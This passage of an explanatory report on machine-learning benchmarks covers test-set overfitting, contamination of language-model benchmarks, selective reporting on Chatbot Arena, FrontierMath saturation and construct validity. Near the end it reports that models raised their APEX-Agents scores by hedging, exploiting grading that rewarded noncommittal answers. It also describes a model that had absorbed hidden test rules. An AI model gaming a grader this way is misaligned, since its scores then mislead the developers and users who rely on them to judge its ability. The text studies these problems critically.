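| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 4 |

Even AIME 2025 covered only about half the models. HumanEval and GSM8K, both from 2021, are no longer standard tests, so developers evidently do abandon benchmarks. Benchmark use seems less permanently concentrated on a few old datasets than the earlier Papers with Code data suggested. But company reports are not research papers, and developers can choose to publish only the results that flatter their models.

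### Whether the NeurIPS track has spread dataset use

The NeurIPS track accepted about 1,600 papers from 2021 to 2025, and a list published by NeurIPS shows 322 of them in 2023. Most introduced a dataset. No study appears to have measured how many other researchers use these datasets, so it is unclear whether the track has spread research across more datasets or mainly added datasets with few users.

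Koch and colleagues' data ends before the track published its first papers, so it can't be used to answer the question. But it does give a reason for doubt. Communities were already making most of their own datasets and then neglecting them, so it isn't clear that they needed more. Koch praised the track for making good datasets more visible, and he also wanted grants for dataset makers outside the elite institutions. He suggested that authors explain why the dataset they use suits their task, which would address the demand for datasets as well as the supply.

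Other evidence suggests that few datasets are heavily reused. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 and found that 82 of them, or 0.3%, accounted for 80% of downloads. Many of the others may have been experiments that their uploaders never expected anyone to use, and one person can download the same dataset many times. *AgentExpt* (2025) linked 108,825 papers to 68,316 evaluation datasets through about 327,000 uses. That averages fewer than five papers per dataset, and the typical dataset probably has fewer because widely used ones raise the average.

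Winning a prize doesn't guarantee that a dataset will be widely used. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), which covers research on educational data, found 286 uses of 172 open datasets. Two datasets that had won a prize from one of the field's conferences were used six times each, but another winner was used only once. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, puts only seven in its most popular group. It also reports over 2,600 citations for AdvBench, which its makers released only as a preprint, so a dataset doesn't need peer review to become popular.

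The same catalogue classes 137 code repositories as stale. That is weak evidence of abandonment, because a finished benchmark may need no further changes and people can keep using it.

The track's subjects may also follow the field's fashions. Vanschoren and Yeung estimated that 15% of the papers accepted in 2021 concerned language. In 2025, 165 of the 497 accepted papers, or 33%, listed language and language models as their main area, according to data from Al Attrach and colleagues. The categories differ between the two years, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the track has drawn attention away from the most popular subject.

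Low reuse alone would not make the track a failure, since a dataset for a small field can have only a few users. It would be more worrying if the track's datasets for popular tasks, such as image classification, also went unused while researchers kept borrowing less suitable ones.

Researchers could get a partial answer now by repeating Koch and colleagues' analysis on the frozen copy of Papers with Code, which runs to mid-2025. To isolate the track's effect, NeurIPS could compare datasets from papers it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be similar in quality. Counting uses would be difficult, though. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) points out that no central record shows which benchmarks researchers run, so studies rely on citations and on GitHub stars, which users give to code they like. A paper may cite a dataset without using it. Authors also refer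 to datasets by inconsistent names, as Longjohn and colleagues explain, so a search can miss some uses.

The count would also have to record which datasets each paper used together. A paper that tests on ImageNet and one new dataset provides broader evidence than a paper that tests on ImageNet alone, although both add one to ImageNet's count.

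## Whether repeated use spoils a public test set

More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, Hardt notes in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. That count excludes the trial runs behind each paper. The benchmark has only 10,000 test images, all of them public. Statisticians want test sets kept hidden because a test set gives a fair estimate of a method's error only if nobody used it to choose the method.

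"Overfitting to the benchmark" can refer to three problems with different causes. Adaptive overfitting happens when researchers choose methods by their earlier scores on the test set, so that scores rise without real improvement. Contamination happens when test examples get into the training data. Saturation happens when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. Keeping the test set private prevents contamination, but researchers who repeatedly receive scores on it can still overfit to it. The benchmark will also saturate once systems are good enough, even if no one misuses it.

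### Testing methods fixed in advance

Suppose researchers choose $k$ methods before anyone sees the $n$ test examples. For a single method, a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, says that the measured error differs from the true error by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The chance that this happens to at least one of the $k$ methods is at most $k$ times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this bound. Setting it equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

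$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $k$ measured errors are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones. For 10,000 test examples, 1,000 methods and $\delta$ = 0.05, the margin $\varepsilon$ is about 2.3 percentage points. It would be 1.4 points for a single method and only 3.0 points for a million, because $k$ appears inside a logarithm. A field could therefore use a test set of this size for decades if researchers ignored each other's scores.

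### How feedback breaks the guarantee

The guarantee fails when researchers use test scores to design their next method, as they do in practice. Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples labeled by coin flips, so that no classifier can be right more than half the time on new examples. An entrant submits 1,000 classifiers that also guess at random, and most score between 49% and 51%. The entrant reverses every answer from any classifier that scores below 50%, so a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%, and then combines all 1,000 classifiers by majority vote.

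After the reversals, about 504 of the 1,000 classifiers are right on a typical test example. This number varies across examples with a standard deviation of about 16, so the majority is right on about 60% of the test set, but still on only half of new examples. The entrant achieved this using only the 1,000 scores, without seeing any test labels.

The scores of the original 1,000 classifiers probably all still fall within the 2.3-point margin. Only the vote exceeds it, because the entrant built the vote from those scores. The entrant could have ended up with any of $2^{1000}$ votes, depending on which classifiers fell below half, and a margin that covered them all would be about 19 points. The false gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{k/n}$, so a vote of 10,000 random classifiers would score about 79%.

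Competitors do not seriously submit random guesses, but they do combine the models that scored well and drop the rest. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that this resembles the strategy in the example.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reveals less about the test set. It compares each new submission with the entrant's previous best. If the new error is lower by more than a set step, such as one percentage point, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. An entrant who submitted 1,000 random classifiers would see the score change only a few times and would learn almost nothing about which ones to combine in a vote.

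The proof relies on the Ladder producing few different sequences of scores. With steps of one point, the score can improve at most about 100 times, regardless of the number of submissions. One can therefore list every sequence an entrant might see, treat all the methods they might submit in response as fixed in advance, and apply the ordinary bound. The Ladder's error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas on a normal leaderboard it can grow with the square root.

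Blum and Hardt guaranteed accuracy only for the best score so far, because earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption, no practical algorithm can accurately score many more than $n^2$ methods chosen in response to feedback. Their guarantee is also loose for test sets of ordinary size. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples, the formula allows an error of about 16 points, more than the false gain in the voting example.

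In their experiments, a deliberate attack quickly made the scores on a leaderboard like Kaggle's misleading, while the Ladder's stayed close to the truth. On real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, the two leaderboards were nearly the same because the entrants had barely overfitted. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to the Ladder and reduced its guaranteed error from about $n^{-1/3}$ to about $n^{-0.4}$. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed a more general method for reusing a test set safely.

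### The remade ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how much overfitting had occurred on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by collecting new test images and rerunning old models. They drew images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, collecting 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the ImageNet results, with one guess allowed per image.

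| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) reports how existing models performed on new test sets built to match the originals. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set. Chance accounts for about one point of each drop. The rest could come from adaptive overfitting, in which repeated use of a test set leads researchers to choose models that suit its particular images, or from a difference between the old and new images.

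Recht and colleagues tested whether overfitting explained the drop in accuracy by comparing older and newer models. Newer models came after more years of tuning on the same test images, so they should have lost the most accuracy if overfitting were the cause, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, a model's new accuracy was about 1.69 times its old accuracy minus 72.7 points. A model that had scored 90% dropped to about 79%, and one that had scored 95% dropped to about 88%, so a five-point gap on the old images became a gap of more than eight points on the new ones. On ImageNet, each point of difference on the old images corresponded to 1.11 points on the new ones.

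The other explanation, that the new images were harder, has some direct support. Each candidate image had a selection frequency, the share of online workers who agreed that it showed the object in question. Models scored 12 points lower on the main new test set than on the original images, but 2 points higher on a set made only of the images with the highest frequencies. The explanation is incomplete, though, because models did much worse on the main new set even though workers had selected its images about as often as the originals (73% against 71%).

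The experiment also can't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's original score by the same number of points. To detect that, ImageNet's makers would have had to set aside a random part of their original images in 2009 and keep it secret.

### Evidence from Kaggle

Kaggle scores each contest submission on two test sets, one for the public score and a secret one for the private score, which decides the winner. Because Kaggle divides the test examples at random, any systematic gap between a submission's two scores should come from overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

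Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, one of which had over 35,000 submissions, the gap between public and private test scores was usually small and about as often positive as negative. Even among the top tenth of submissions, it was typically under one percentage point, though often larger than chance would produce. Five contests had big gaps, but they had other faults. One had divided its data unevenly, three had a public or private test set of at most 209 examples, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

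Kaggle's conditions, however, discourage overfitting more than those of a public benchmark. The site limits how often people can submit, and entrants know that a lucky public score won't win them the prize, which depends on a second test. Papers can report CIFAR-10 results without a second test. The ImageNet study complements the Kaggle one by covering a benchmark that researchers could use without limit, although it can't isolate overfitting as cleanly.

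The worst case may have been avoided partly because models resemble each other. If 1,000 networks make nearly the same mistakes, testing them all is little more likely to produce a lucky score than testing a few. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* proves a tighter bound based on this similarity. Another possible reason is that researchers, somewhat like the Ladder, mostly publish and build on clear improvements and forget the rest. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour either explanation.

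### Why rankings last longer than scores

Hardt concludes that benchmarks are good for ranking models but that their absolute scores don't carry over to other data. Results on ImageNet support both claims. The best model's score overestimated its accuracy on very similar pictures by 11 points, but the ranking correctly placed ResNet above AlexNet. Models within a point of each other did change places on those pictures, so the ranking is not a reliable guide to small differences.

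Rankings can stay the same under much larger changes in the data. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group built a dataset called ImageNot that matched ImageNet only in its size and number of categories. The researchers used captions to select its images from a noisy web crawl. When they trained well-known network designs from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, with similar relative improvements. This is strong evidence that the gains on ImageNet came from real progress in network design, at least for image classification.

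Hardt gives reasons to doubt that rankings of language models are as stable as ImageNet's. One is that ImageNet's competitors all trained on the same images, whereas each language model's developer assembles its own training data from the web, so a weaker model may have seen more material resembling the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. This is practical when a model's weights are public, but otherwise requires the developer's help.

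Developers now average results over many tasks, and some ways of averaging make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two more models join that lose to both on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2. B's average stays at 1.67, so B now leads even though neither model's own results have changed.

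### Test questions in the training data

Contamination used to require a mistake, such as the shared patients in the brain-tumour collections on Kaggle. It is now a normal risk with language models, because developers train them on so much text that they can't be sure what it includes. Anyone can post a public test set, or a worked solution to it, on a page that a web crawler later copies. The hosting rules of dataset tracks add to the risk, because data that researchers can easily find and load is also more likely to be collected by accident.

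Outsiders struggle to prove contamination because they rarely see the training data. They can check whether a model assigns unusually high probability to the test questions, whether it can complete a question given the first half, or whether it does worse on newly written questions of the same type. Each result can also occur without contamination. For example, a model may do worse on the new questions because they are harder, as the new ImageNet pictures apparently were.

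*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses more direct evidence. It tests base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote other questions from the same test set, with the official answers. One reproduced four programming problems in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the official answer exactly, ignoring differences in spacing and capitals.

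The table shows the share of three test sets that leaked, along with each model's average score on 20 benchmarks before and after the researchers marked every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval (programming) | GSM8K (mathematics) | OpenBookQA (science) | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
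| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. It is too harsh to be an estimate of ability, because a model may be able to solve a question even if it has memorised it. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.21% to 17.21%, but only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked, so ERNIE answered about 86% of those correctly (17.21/19.9). On OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives about 97%, close to its original score of 98.6%.

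ERNIE may therefore be a good model that was also trained on the answers. Or it may have memorised the remaining questions without reproducing them word for word, which the strict matching rule would miss. Its high scores are consistent with either explanation, so they are poor evidence of ability even if they are about right. Long passages in the original order suggest that the training data included copies of the test files, but the findings don't establish that anyone at Baidu added them on purpose.

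Models can also learn about tests during later training. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents computer tasks and checks the results with hidden tests. One task is to write a harmony in the style of Bach, and its instructions don't give the pitch range for each voice. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list its instructions, its answer included the exact ranges that the hidden test checks for all four voices, which a model is unlikely to guess by chance. During normal task solving, its output mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge identified these cases, so some may be wrong.

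*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes leaked test questions from "benchmaxxing", in which developers tune a model to a benchmark's style without using its test questions. When other researchers slightly changed 89 familiar programming tasks, Kimi's success rate dropped from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Tuning or leaked questions could explain these drops, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder, which would account for part of the drops.

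### Publishing only the best score

A company can also get a misleading score without training on any test question if it tests many versions of a model and publishes the best result. The margin in the bound for methods fixed in advance depends on $k$, the number of methods tested, but a reader who sees one score assumes that $k$ is 1. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations too high.

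Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. On this public site, users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a widely quoted ranking. Singh and colleagues found that the site let a few companies test versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. The version on the leaderboard also didn't have to be the one the public could use.

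The companies also received unequal amounts of data from the site's volunteers. Google and OpenAI each received an estimated fifth of it, while 83 models with public weights together received 29.7%. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training a model on different proportions of this data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement at answering what people ask, but it still gives an advantage to whoever receives more of the data. The experiment doesn't establish that any company trained its models this way.

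Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that its models appeared too rarely. Singh and colleagues disclose this, and base their conclusions on two million recorded comparisons, 243 models and their own private submissions. Their main proposals don't particularly favour Cohere. They want the site to publish every score permanently, limit each company to a few private versions at a time, show models to users on a fair schedule, and remove old models openly and in equal proportions.

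### FrontierMath and saturation

FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in little more than a year, whereas MNIST took many years. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. The group's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes 50 research-level problems, 48 of which were private, that can take experts weeks to solve. The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%.

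| Model | Tier 4 score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The last row is for a revised test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a review published in June 2026 found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven, which left 43, two of them public. Some of the jump from 38% to 97.6% may therefore come from correcting or removing faulty problems, but most of it must be real, since these changes affected only 19 of the 50. Later that September, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, on the Chinese technology site QbitAI, that Astra had also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before.

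OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had exclusive access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions, which is an obvious reason to suspect its models' scores. But its models did worse on those 28 problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems that OpenAI had and 50% of those it did not. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25% and 55% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Access to the answers can't explain Astra's score either, unless Epoch AI shared more problems in the meantime. Even if all seven removed problems came from the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld, 13 would remain, and Astra missed at most one of them.

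Tier 4 has therefore saturated because AI systems became good enough at this kind of mathematics, not because reuse spoiled the test. It can no longer rank the best models, since a single problem separates 97.6% from a perfect score. ERNIE's 100% on HumanEval is weaker evidence of ability, because 96.3% of the problems had leaked.

How people run a benchmark can also affect whether it counts as saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles in the form of unfamiliar games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark's organisers measured 62.7% with their standard software on a mostly private test set.

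Epoch AI has already introduced a harder test. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the problems (3%). The makers can publish all the questions because there were no answers to leak. Once someone publishes a solution, though, that problem is no longer a fair test for later models. The approach also works only in subjects where a machine can check an answer that no person knows.

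### Hidden tests and open data

Repositories and dataset tracks are meant to let anyone download a dataset, inspect it and repeat the published experiments. Each way of protecting a test set limits some of this.

Hiding the questions works well against contamination. It doesn't prevent adaptive overfitting, because the majority vote needed only scores, so the organisers must also limit submissions or publish less precise results. Hiding the questions also makes errors in them harder to find. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems were faulty, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, but the true figure turned out to be six times as high. If the problems had been public, outside mathematicians would probably have found many of the errors sooner. People must also trust whoever holds the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*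 (2025) examines the risks of relying on such private evaluators, and Chatbot Arena's unannounced private testing is a good example of those risks.

If a benchmark's questions are replaced regularly, the old ones can be made public. But scores from different years are then hard to compare, since even the careful copy of ImageNet's test set shifted accuracy by more than 11 points. Some benchmarks choose each new round of questions to be ones the current best models get wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

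Makers can also publish a test set in a form that makes cheating easier to detect. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) mentions two ways. One is to put a unique string of characters in every file, so that developers can filter the files out of their training data and others can check whether a model can reproduce the string. This depends on developers doing the filtering and on people copying the string along with the questions. The other is to write questions with several acceptable answers and pick one at random as the official answer. If each question has two acceptable answers, a model that wasn't trained on the answer key should match the official answers only about half the time, and a much higher score would show that the key was in its training data.

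For most new datasets, the best compromise is probably to publish nearly everything and withhold a random part of the test set. Researchers could inspect and reuse the public part, while a neutral body scored models on the withheld part, as NIST did for DARPA in the 1980s. A model that did much better on the public questions would probably have overfitted to or trained on them. Kaggle's contests and FrontierMath both allowed this comparison, which revealed no serious cheating by entrants in either case.

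Withholding part of a test set takes little effort if the makers do it at the start, but nobody can properly recreate a withheld part later. Dataset tracks could ask for one when authors submit a benchmark and let a few reviewers inspect it in confidence. Somebody would then have to store it and run the tests for years, which is more work than hosting a file. This would be worth doing mainly for the few benchmarks that become popular, but makers can't know in advance whether theirs will be one of them.

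## What a benchmark score entitles anyone to claim

A high benchmark score may not show a broader ability, even if the model has never seen the test questions. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" introduced GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and described the problems as useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. A model that solves 95% of them without having seen them before is good at school mathematics, but it may not be good at reasoning about a contract or a medical case.

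Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people take it to measure. The term comes from psychology, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote about it in 1955. Psychologists wanted to test traits they couldn't observe directly, such as personality, which they call constructs. Reasoning, language understanding and safety are also constructs.

### Three properties that people confuse with construct validity

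Label accuracy means that the official answers are correct. If 5% of the official answers to GSM8K were wrong, a perfect model would score 95%. Statistical reliability means that the model would get much the same score on another batch of problems from the same source. Validity in a new setting means that the result holds for different data, such as problems from another country's textbooks.

GSM8K could do well on all three and still be a poor test of reasoning if, for instance, models solved the problems by recognising a few common types. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which uses GSM8K as a worked example, notes that the dataset's makers attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and recommends measuring how much each contributes. It concludes that GSM8K is generally valid for school mathematics, but that anyone who uses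 the result as evidence of logical reasoning needs to explain the connection.

Researchers can correct a faulty answer key, add examples to make a score more reliable, or collect data elsewhere to test a new setting, but none of this helps if the test measures the wrong thing. To establish construct validity, they have to say what the intended ability consists of and then look for evidence that the test requires it.

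### Errors in the answer key

Label accuracy is the easiest of these properties to measure. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets using confident learning, an algorithm that flags examples where a trained model gives a high probability to a label other than the official one. People then checked the flagged examples. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody checked the examples that weren't flagged.

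In a test set of 10,000 examples, a 3.3% error rate means 330 wrong labels, which is more than the gap between the top models on many leaderboards. Yet when Northcutt and colleagues removed or corrected the errors, the models' rankings stayed the same.

Suppose 3.3% of a test set's labels are wrong. Model A gets 95% of the correctly labelled examples right and model B gets 93%. On the wrongly labelled ones, both give the true answer and lose the point. They score 91.9% and 89.9%, which is about three points too low for each, but A still leads by almost two. The order could change if B reproduced more of the annotators' mistakes than A, which is possible because the same people often label the training set and the test set.

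Wrong labels therefore matter more for a reported accuracy than for a ranking, at least when errors are this rare. They are more serious when a test has as many faulty problems as the original FrontierMath, or when the best models have only a few points left to gain.

### From a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, rather than of the benchmark itself. They write the relationship as

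$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M$ is the measured result, $A$ is a set of assumptions and $I$ is the conclusion. The same score can support a modest conclusion and fail to support an ambitious one, because the ambitious one needs more assumptions. They borrow an image from Michael Kane, a researcher on educational testing, who compared the steps to the spans of a bridge. One weak span can bring down the conclusion even if the others hold.

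On ImageNet's original test images, the neural network ResNet-152 is 78.3% accurate and AlexNet is 56.5% accurate. The table applies four of Freiesleben and Zezulka's steps to the claim that ResNet-152 is better than AlexNet at recognising what is in a photograph.

| Step | Conclusion | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | ResNet-152 is more accurate on new photographs collected in the same way | The test images did not influence either network's design; they are an independent random sample; there are enough of them |
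| Extrapolation | It is more accurate on other image datasets | The order holds on related data and problems; other metrics give similar results |
| Conceptualisation | It is better at image classification | The test captures what the task involves; the images represent their categories; the metric reflects success |
| Decision | A wildlife park should use it to sort pictures from its cameras | The choice serves the park's purpose; it is fair to the groups affected; it has no harmful side effects |

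The generalisation step is well supported for the ranking, though researchers reused the test images for years. When Recht and colleagues collected new images, both networks lost accuracy but ResNet-152 stayed far ahead. For extrapolation, Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a 2019 study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, who tested 16 ImageNet models on other datasets, such as CIFAR-10, and found that the models ranked in almost the same order. But small distortions of an image can sharply reduce accuracy, so the claim may not extend to blurred or noisy pictures.

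The conceptualisation step depends more on argument than on measurement. About 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label, and the competition's five-guess rule was an odd way to allow for this. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a program that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks, while one that names two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the mailbox and street sign are in the picture. When experts relabelled images with every label that applied, the differences between models shrank, so some of the measured progress may have come from guessing which label the annotators had chosen.

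Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at image classification, but not about how accurate they are in general. A wildlife park choosing a model for its cameras would also need to consider how much computation each one requires. ResNet-152 requires much more per picture than AlexNet, which could rule it out for a camera that runs on a small battery.

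Another step, called predictability, applies when researchers want to conclude that nobody could do much better. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used a long-running survey of American families to predict how children's lives turned out at 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff. One might conclude that lives are inherently unpredictable.

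The low scores have two other possible explanations. The survey recorded 12,942 variables but covered only 4,242 families, so the programs had few examples to learn from. It also missed things that mattered. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families and found that one girl had done better at school than predicted because of strong support from people outside her immediate family. The low scores do support the narrower claim that predictions from the data usually available will be poor. The scores are weak evidence about which team was best, because resampling the test data changed the winner for school grades more than half the time.

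### The argument against general benchmarks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no dataset can measure general ability. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to flexible, general AI. ImageNet came to stand for vision, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, for language understanding.
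2. Every dataset is limited. Particular people chose its tasks and examples at a particular time, often from whatever was available.
3. A limited test can measure a broad ability only if its contents represent that ability, and to check this one needs an account of what the ability includes.
4. No one has such an account of general vision, general language understanding or general intelligence.
5. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore evidence about the tasks they contain, and not about general ability.

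Few people would dispute that datasets are limited, so the argument depends mainly on the third and fourth premises. A defender could reply that a test of broad abilities doesn't need a complete list of what it covers. A driving test samples a few streets, and examiners still learn something about how the candidate will drive on others. But examiners know roughly what driving involves and have long experience of how people who pass go on to drive. Nobody has comparable experience of how a language model's exam results relate to everything else it might do.

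A benchmark can be useful without measuring generality. Raji and colleagues accept this but object to how people describe the benchmarks. The ImageNot results suggest that ImageNet identified better network designs whether or not it measured general vision, and that is all a developer needs when choosing between two designs. But a higher score doesn't entitle the developer to claim that the winning design understands images.

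*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) takes the objection further. It argues that correct answers don't establish general intelligence, because a program may reach them by other means. Winogrande, for example, is a set of sentence puzzles meant to require common sense, but a program may be able to solve them from statistical patterns in the wording. On this view, benchmarks are appropriate when the task itself is the goal, such as reading X-rays.

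This is a sensible rule, but it doesn't guarantee validity even for narrow tasks. The brain-tumour collections on Kaggle had a narrow, useful task, but programs could still have scored well by recognising where a scan came from. The same paper also argues that benchmarks can't test the ability to create new insights, because their questions have known answers. That is no longer true of every benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions on FrontierMath Erdős are new mathematics, though they reveal little about the model's ability outside mathematics.

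The argument therefore succeeds against the claim that a score measures general intelligence. It has less force against the weaker claim that a system which does well on many unrelated tests will probably do well on the next one, a prediction that people can check.

### How well benchmark papers support their claims

Bean and colleagues studied how often papers that introduce language model benchmarks justify their claims about what the benchmarks measure. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, including NeurIPS, mostly from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model cut these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each one.

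| What the paper contained | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability tested | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

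Most papers defined what they were testing, but nearly half of these definitions were of disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. A disputed definition is still better than none, because readers can see which meaning the makers intended. The lack of statistics is harder to excuse, because calculating a margin of error for a percentage takes one line of code, and without it readers can't tell whether a two-point lead is real.

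A benchmark may leave out part of an ability, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation, or reward something unrelated to it, which they call construct irrelevance. Questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest, are an example of underrepresentation. Contestants may not use calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME scores therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers. At least 27% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied partly on material chosen, like these questions, for convenience.

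Construct irrelevance can lower a score unfairly. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model could know the answer and lose the point over a misplaced bracket. Construct irrelevance can also raise a score. Mercor (2026), a company that provides experts to train and test AI models, found in July that models were improving their scores on its APEX-Agents benchmark by hedging, because the grading rewarded noncommittal answers, much as ImageNet's five guesses did. After Mercor changed the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 stayed in first place but other models changed positions, so part of the earlier ranking had reflected hedging instead of skill at professional work.

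The percentages in the review are approximate. Two experts independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted. A paper that doesn't discuss validity may still describe a valid test. The share of valid tests could also be lower than 53.4%, since that figure includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

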